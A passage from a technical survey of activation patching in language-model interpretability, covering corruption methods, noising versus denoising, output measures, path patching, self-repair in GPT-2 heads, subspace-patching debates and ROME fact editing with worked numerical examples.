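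Researchers still use mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends it on the grounds that implausible activations should harm performance much more often than they help. A circuit that performs well with the rest of the model mean-ablated is therefore unlikely to owe its success to such activations. The paper also tests whether ablating the circuit itself destroys performance.

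### Activations outside the normal range

Noise and ablation can both create states the model never reaches by itself, which raises the question of what such a patch means. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens when an experimenter replaces only part of a vector. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, and two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to its centre. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that the same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such shifts for three common methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes to an activation.

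A shift in activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a unit that is always inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units whose summed output decides between classes A and B. Real members of class A produce a positive score through the first or second unit, and real members of class B score zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B activation raises its score to 0.5. This is the expected result, but the score comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every real member of either class.

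Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often patches produce the expected answer by causing abnormal activity in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. When an intervention produced the expected answer, they reran it while keeping later MLP neurons at the last position within the ranges they take on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the answer depended on abnormal activity, its lead over the alternative should shrink, so they counted the cases in which it shrank by more than a typical lead. They found no such cases among patches that copied a full residual-stream vector between real prompts. For the other standard interventions, the share was at most 0.8%.

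To find out what this test could detect, Liu and Chen gave the models artificial pathways that stay inactive on all the benchmark prompts. The test caught 80–94% of the successes that relied on an artificial pathway when the pathway drove single neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. The result for full patches is therefore some evidence against the first kind of artefact but little evidence against the second. It also does not extend to Gaussian noise, which they did not test.

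Checking whether the patched activation looks normal is not a good substitute. On a pronoun task, in all four models, patched activations tended to be closer to natural ones when the patch succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the answer after a small change to the activation, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

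### Noising and denoising

Denoising identifies activations sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising identifies those necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the AND and OR gates mentioned earlier using three components, where A and B feed into C and only C affects the output.

| Component patched | AND gate, denoising | AND gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | OR gate, noising |
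|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | No effect | Breaks | Restores | No effect |
| B alone | No effect | Breaks | Restores | No effect |
| C alone | Restores | Breaks | Restores | Breaks |

Denoising misses both inputs of the AND gate, and noising misses both inputs of the OR gate. Either direction finds C.

In another invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds all four.

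Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. Restoring the neuron alone is enough because its clean activation already reflects both words. A strong denoising effect in a late layer may therefore not show which earlier parts produced the signal.

A narrower corrupted prompt can reveal the missing parts. If the experimenter replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", restoring the head's output is enough to bring back "Prize". If only "Peace" changes, restoring its embedding is enough.

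*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections between components by whether noising, denoising or both detect them. A connection that only noising detects counts as part of an AND gate, and one that only denoising detects counts as part of an OR gate. A connection that both detect counts as part of a third type of gate, the adder, whose inputs contribute independently. On the indirect-object task, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. This fits the idea that AND gates combine necessary steps and OR gates hold backups.

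Chen and colleagues also removed one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little, and in adders, removing two did much more than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the sorting, because noising had already failed to find those connections one at a time. The labels also depend on how many connections each direction keeps. If one direction keeps many more than the other, some adders get the wrong label, so they kept the two numbers about equal.

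An attention head's effect can differ greatly between denoising and noising. On the indirect-object task with three new names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575 on the logit difference for head 9.9, a name mover, which was the largest of any head. Its noising effect was 0.294, the twelfth largest. Nine heads that help to work out which name occurs twice showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, in 19th place. Their output matters only in combination with signals that are absent when the prompt contains no repeated name.

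However, the gates are a simplification. Four backup heads that behave like name movers also ranked higher under denoising than under noising, as members of an OR gate would. If the name movers were compensating for these heads, ablating the name movers should have increased the backup heads' noising effects, but it made almost no difference for three of the four.

The two directions agree more when the prompts are more similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small once for each direction and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, 0.919 when their names were swapped, and 0.509 when all the names were new. The gap between the directions depends on how much changing the prompt changes the activations of the component and the rest of the model.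 However, using similar prompts also hides every component that handles what the prompts share.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching components one at a time, even in both directions, generally cannot show whether a head would have the same effect after an earlier head had changed. To find out, an experimenter has to change the earlier head and then compare two runs, one with the later head's clean output held in place and one with a replacement. Kadu and colleagues did this for a steering head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the steering head shifted the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual magnitude. They treat the result as exploratory, but it suggests that two particular heads can act almost independently even in a circuit with large interactions elsewhere.

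### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Let r be the right answer to the clean prompt and r′ the right answer to the corrupted one. The logit difference is LD = logit(r) − logit(r′). For denoising, Zhang and Nanda define the effect of a patch in three ways:

Probability: P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

Normalised logit difference: (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

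KL divergence: D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

Here D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)], summed over all tokens x. It is zero when the output distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they diverge.

Logit difference suits a transformer because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are an almost linear function of that stream. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference usually does so whatever the starting value, whereas the resulting change in probability can be large or very small depending on that value.

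Suppose only two answers are possible, so that P(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−LD)), where LD is the logit difference. Five independent components each add 2 to LD, raising it from −6 in the corrupted run to 4 in the clean run. Restoring one component raises LD from −6 to −4, a normalised effect of 0.2, which correctly matches the component's one-fifth share of the gap. The probability rises only from 0.25% to 1.8%, out of a total gap of 98 percentage points, and the five separate effects on probability sum to about 8 points. Measured by probability, each component looks negligible and the group seems to work only in combination, although the components do not interact.

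Probability is even less suitable for components that lower the right answer's score, because it cannot fall below zero. The indirect-object circuit contains two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10. After token replacement, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The effects of all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and the detection threshold was two standard deviations below the mean, at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To be detected, a head had to remove about 90% of the remaining probability.

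Head 11.10 reduced the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.008, or by almost three quarters. Its score of −0.022 on the probability measure was not enough to detect it, but logit difference did. If these averages came from a single prompt, the log-odds of the answer would have fallen by about 1.3. The same fall in log-odds from a probability of 50% would have lowered the probability by 29 percentage points. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability dropped to 0.0005, and only logit difference still detected the two harmful heads.

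The choice of measure also affects where factual recall appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda restored five-layer MLP windows at each position in GPT-2 XL, then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. Under token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens therefore had a larger total effect than the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had located recall.

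The output measure may also partly explain why restoring a window of layers together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in Meng and colleagues' work, the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The nonlinear conversion from logits to probabilities could produce some of this excess, as it did with the five components above. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because windows typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum across the measures and corruption methods that Zhang and Nanda tried. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

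Logit difference rises when the right answer gains or the wrong one loses, and a patch can lower the wrong answer merely by damaging the model. If the logit difference is −5 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, a patch that leaves both answers equally likely scores 0.5 without restoring any knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. Logit difference also ignores any component that raises both answers equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names but not for studying how it predicts that a name comes next.

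KL divergence can be used without choosing a pair of answers, so it suits behaviours that affect the whole output. It counts any departure from the clean distribution as a loss, including changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task. In the indirect-object experiment with token replacement, using it identified the same heads as using logit difference.

Two other measures can exaggerate differences between components. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes a competitor, so it attributes the whole effect to whichever component triggers that change. In their study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a measure that divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny after token replacement, and Zhang and Nanda found that dividing by it turned modest differences between layers into an extremely sharp peak.

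### Recommended settings and exceptions

| Choice | Usual setting | Main exceptions | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Token replacement, with several variants | Gaussian noise if no partner prompt has matching tokens; mean ablation to remove a component's whole contribution | The corrupted run still gives the right answer; a head with a known role gets the wrong sign |
| Direction | Both | Noising alone for steps that depend on one another; denoising alone for suspected backups | Only late components appear, or every single patch has little effect |
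| Measure | Logit difference, with each answer's logit checked separately | KL divergence if no pair of answers captures the behaviour; accuracy to confirm a finished circuit | Harmful components never appear; the score rises only because the wrong answer loses |

The evidence for preferring token replacement comes mainly from GPT-2 and from tasks with short, regular prompts. The arithmetic results in GPT-J show that noise does not always produce the sharper map, so there is no standard way to convert one kind of result into the other.

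The case for running both directions is stronger in larger models. With three new names, the rank correlation between noising and denoising fell from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the later-year task, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. When the correlation is this low, a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other.

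## Choosing what to patch: residual stream, heads, paths and subspaces

After fixing the prompts, the direction and the output measure, the experimenter must choose which activations to copy. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then moving to heads and neurons, and finally testing the connections between them. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small illustrates well what each step adds, because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model performs it from input to output. The prompts combined 15 sentence templates with random names. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

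### Following information through the residual stream

The clean prompt in Nanda's *Attribution Patching* opens with "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "John gave the bag to". The model should complete it with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is "John". Nanda uses denoising, patching the residual-stream state from the clean run into the corrupted run at one layer and one position at a time, and measures the effect with the logit difference.

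The prompt has 14 tokens, but only the last five can show an effect. The first nine are the same in both prompts, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so their states are also the same. In the early layers, restoring the state at the second "John" brings back the answer. Around layers 7 and 8 this stops working, and restoring the state at the last token, "to", starts working. Restoring the states at the tokens in between, "gave", "the" and "bag", has little effect at any layer.

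The start and end of this pattern follow from the set-up, because the prompts differ only in the second name and the answer has to reach the last position, as in causal tracing. The experiment also shows that the switch happens abruptly, in layers 7 and 8, and that the information does not stop at a token in between.

Using a single pair of prompts can distort effect sizes. GPT-2 small has a fixed bias that raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total logit difference in Nanda's example. Using each prompt once as clean and once as corrupted cancels this bias.

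If an experimenter copies a layer's residual stream from the clean run at every position, the patched run becomes identical to the clean run from that layer on, because later layers compute their outputs only from these states. This fully restores the clean answer whichever layer the experimenter picks, so residual-stream patching is informative only when some positions keep their corrupted states.

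A successful patch shows where information is at a given depth, but not where the model computed it or how it will use it. The state at the last token, "to", after layer 8 contains everything that earlier layers wrote there. Nanda describes two mechanisms that would produce the same map. In one, the model detects at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and sends that result to the last token. In the other, it copies the name "John" to the last token, and later heads pick whichever name in the sentence is not "John". In both cases, information moves from the second "John" to the last token in layers 7 and 8. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires patching the heads that move it.

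### The circuit by head type

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads of seven types. The table describes them for Nanda's clean prompt.

| Type | Heads | Position | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
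| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Signal the repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
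| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Mostly copy names, chiefly when the name movers are out of action |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) explain the switch in Nanda's map. They are in layers 7 and 8, attend from the last token to the second "John", and move the signal from there to the last token.

Wang and colleagues tested what the signal contains by patching the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from prompts that changed the repeated name and its position separately. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching. Replacing only the name with an unrelated one lowered it to 2.45. Reversing only the position lowered it to −0.99, which means the wrong answer now had a higher logit than the right one. Reversing both gave −3.16. The heads therefore carry both the name and a pointer to where it first occurred, and the pointer matters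 more. Nanda's pair of prompts could not have shown this, because changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" reverses both.

Patching alone did not establish what the heads do, so for the name movers, Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the output favoured most, compared with under 20% for an average head. This supports the claim that the name movers copy names in general, not just in sentences about who gave what to whom.

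### Path patching

The model recomputes everything after a patched head, so an S-inhibition head could affect the output directly or through any later head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that component patching cannot distinguish. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or partly cancels its signal. Patching either component changes the output in both structures.

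Path patching tests such a connection by letting the change in one component, the sender, reach only chosen receivers. A receiver can be the final residual-stream state or one of an attention head's three inputs: the query, which determines what the head looks for, the key, which determines what each position offers for matching, or the value, which determines what the head copies. Wang and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

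1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and store all activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Recompute the MLP layers, and record the value each receiver would take.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receivers with the recorded values and recomputing everything after them.
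4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks every route through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so "direct" here means only that the route passes through no other attention head.

Wang and colleagues used this procedure to work backward from the output. Their new prompts contained three unrelated names, which makes the experiment a form of noising. They first took the final state as the receiver. Patching the paths from the name movers greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching those from the negative name movers greatly increased it. They then took the name movers' queries as receivers and found the S-inhibition heads. Using the values of the S-inhibition heads as receivers, they found duplicate-token and induction heads, and using the keys of the induction heads,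 they found the previous-token heads. The S-inhibition heads are an example of mediation because they affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

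y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own label makes it possible to change one path and leave the others alone:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the experimenter sets x₃ to a different input and keeps x₀, x₁ and x₂ the same. If y doesn't change, the path from f₀ through f₁ does not matter for these inputs. Patching f₀ everywhere would change x₁ as well, so the result would combine f₀'s direct effect on y with its effect through f₁. The drawback of testing paths separately is that their number doubles with each added layer.

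A claim about a mechanism then becomes a list of the paths that matter. All other paths receive the different input, and the resulting change in output measures what the claim leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this method to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. Under the standard account, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token at each position, and an induction head uses that information to continue a repeated phrase. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss, where 0% means no better than cutting the heads off.

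Adding paths raised the figure to 73.5%. Some of these paths let the induction heads match several recent tokens instead of one. Others reflected one head's separate tendency to promote certain earlier tokens whether or not a phrase repeats. The standard account was correct but covered only a minority of what the heads did.

A high score does not mean the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any subset that holds a majority determines the result, so a list can score perfectly and still omit nearly half the components.

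### Backup heads and self-repair

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked them out together by mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected. When they repeated path patching to the output after the knockout, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also pushed less against "Mary", and one of them, head 10.7, now pushed in its favour.

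Wang and colleagues used a threshold they call arbitrary to choose the eight heads they labelled backup name movers, and these heads don't all behave alike. Four behave much like name movers, and two attend to both names equally and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

They suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backup components to form. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

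McGrath and colleagues measured the compensation by comparing each layer's direct effect with what they call its "total effect". They computed the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits. For the total effect, they ablated the layer, let the rest of the model recompute, and measured the change in the logit. This is the total effect of changing the layer's activation, not the prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

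When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the lost logit across 1,209 factual prompts, so a layer that adds 1 to the answer's logit would seem to add only about 0.3. The paper's 92% figure for layer 23 is the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains, so it measures how predictable the compensation is across prompts, not how much of the loss it restores.

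Some of the compensation came from later attention layers taking over. For example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

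Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text, using up to a million tokens for each of several models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in the later layers of every model they show. It was incomplete on average, and it varied so much between tokens that no single correction factor could recover a head's direct effect from its ablation score. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation.

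Part of this repair involves no head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the final residual-stream state by dividing it by a factor S proportional to its length. A head that promotes the right token usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the state, so removing it makes the state shorter and the new factor, S′, smaller. Everything that remains is then scaled up. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

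Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. An experimenter can remove the self-repair caused by rescaling by freezing the scaling factor during the ablation. Avoiding zero ablation also helps, because zero ablation tends to change the length of the state most.

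The name "backup" may also be misleading. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing is damaged. They also begin to copy names on the indirect-object task when they receive the residual-stream state that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act on it first and remove it. On this view, the model has several heads that can copy names, and no special mechanism for detecting damage. Some heads, such as previous-token and induction heads, seem to have no such substitute, though Rushing and Nanda describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

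Noising one component at a time therefore gives some important heads scores that are too low. These heads usually still stand out, because 30% of a large effect is still large and most components have almost no effect. The ranking is less reliable near the cut-off, where a head with strong backup can rank below a less important head that has none. The backup heads can also score near zero, because they contribute little as long as the name movers work.

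Patching components together can reveal redundancy that patching them one at a time misses. An experimenter can noise the name movers alone, the suspected backups alone, and then both groups together. If the joint loss in logit difference is well above the sum of the separate losses, at least one group was compensating for the other. To identify the kind of redundancy, the experimenter can record each later head's direct effect before and after noising the first group. Nanda calls the redundancy parallel if the heads were doing the same work all along and do not respond to each other, and serial if the second head changes its behaviour when the first one fails.

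Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by knocking out the same set of heads in the circuit and in the full model, then checking whether the two still performed alike. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers matched the intact model about as well as the full circuit did. But when they removed whole groups of heads from both, the model performed much better than the simpler circuit, which had no substitutes for them. The full circuit passed this test, but it failed when a search looked for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. Some of these sets left a gap in logit difference of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit's 26 heads do not include everything the model can fall back on.

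### Patching a single direction

A head or an MLP layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch only part of an activation. Let a be the activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ the activation from the other run, and v a vector of length 1. Patching along v gives

a + [(a′ − a) · v] v

This replaces the part of a along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Many researchers find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues that adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

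Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that such a search can find a direction the model does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected to the output but dormant (zero for every input). Patching only the first or second unit therefore doesn't change the output.

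Now we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its part along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output. The variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one, and we can't tell from the output alone that the effect came through a different unit.

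This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-position signal in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP neurons and one in the residual stream, both at the last token, and patched each between prompts that differed in the order of the first two names. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

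| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

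For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the name movers' queries cannot read, and removing it made little difference. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part that cannot reach the output, and patching all the neurons did not move the answer toward the wrong name at all. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Because random weights contain no learned information about names, finding such a direction is poor evidence that a layer represents them.

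They consider the residual stream a safer place to look because everything that earlier components add at the last position passes through it, including the signal from the S-inhibition heads. That signal can bypass the MLP layer, so a second, artificial route can run through that layer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a patch that exploits this reveals a fact about the network's geometry. They also use the toy network to challenge the test in the table. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the genuine carrier, but it too has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction loses 80% of its effect,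 so the test would reject it.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but rescaling removes the loss. At length 1, the vector produces the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The test still doesn't work in the toy network, because the connected part of the misleading direction also points along (0, 2, 1) and so passes after rescaling too. The network has only one connected direction, which is too few for the test to separate the two cases. GPT-2's MLP layers have hundreds, and according to Wu and colleagues the original code did rescale, so this objection does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

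Wu and colleagues' objection to the output measure applies to GPT-2 itself. They consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and say the fall in logit difference makes it look like a success. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

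The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect-object task, they flipped about 70% of answers through the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% through the MLP neurons. The groups disagree about what a hidden route means. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can also describe the MLP layer as holding two copies of the signal that normally cancel, and that in the toy network the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary. They find the two-copy description implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then hold such a pair. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure.

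Changes in the output cannot show which description is correct, because both predict the same changes. Makelov and colleagues therefore examined which components write to a direction and which read from it. The S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction that the team studied. This direction is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

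## What tracing shows about where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues' claim that the middle MLP layers store facts needs evidence beyond their traces. Restoring a state in one layer can bring back the answer "Seattle" even if the weights that supply the city are in another layer.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change the model's answer about a subject. In an MLP layer, a matrix W turns the neuron activations into the layer's output, and ROME treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the output Wk.

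Suppose the edit should move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME computes k by averaging over short texts that end with the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. Finally, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

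where C records how the neurons vary together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so the edit has little effect on subjects for which this product is small.

Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. An edit should make the model prefer the new answer on the edited prompt and on paraphrases of it. It should not change the model's answers about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements.

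| Method | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Old answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

Fine-tuning one layer spread the new answer to most of the similar subjects, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on about half the paraphrases. ROME did well on all three measures, and its results on GPT-J were similar.

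Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalised best to paraphrases at layer 18, next to the centre of the strongest MLP window in the average trace. This is good evidence that a middle MLP layer can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but weaker evidence about where the original fact was. The search for v can return any output that makes later layers produce "Paris", so the edit may override "Seattle" wherever that came from.

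### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

The match at layer 18 is between two averages. If a trace shows where the model stores a particular fact, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where its own trace is strongest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

For each fact and layer, they added noise to the subject, restored five adjacent MLP outputs, and measured how much of the lost probability came back, using the largest effect at any token. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine layers between 1 and 28, one at a time. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

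Many facts had their strongest tracing effects well outside the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. In a regression across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%.

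These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance probably comes from the contrast between that layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained share only to 30.3%.

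Injecting a false fact also differs from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried versions of the edit that resemble tracing more closely. They ran each version with ROME, MEMIT (a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers.

| Editing task | Goal | Most that tracing added to the variance explained by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false answer | 0.2 points |
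| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing, which probably explains why it shows the strongest relation between tracing effects and editing success. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

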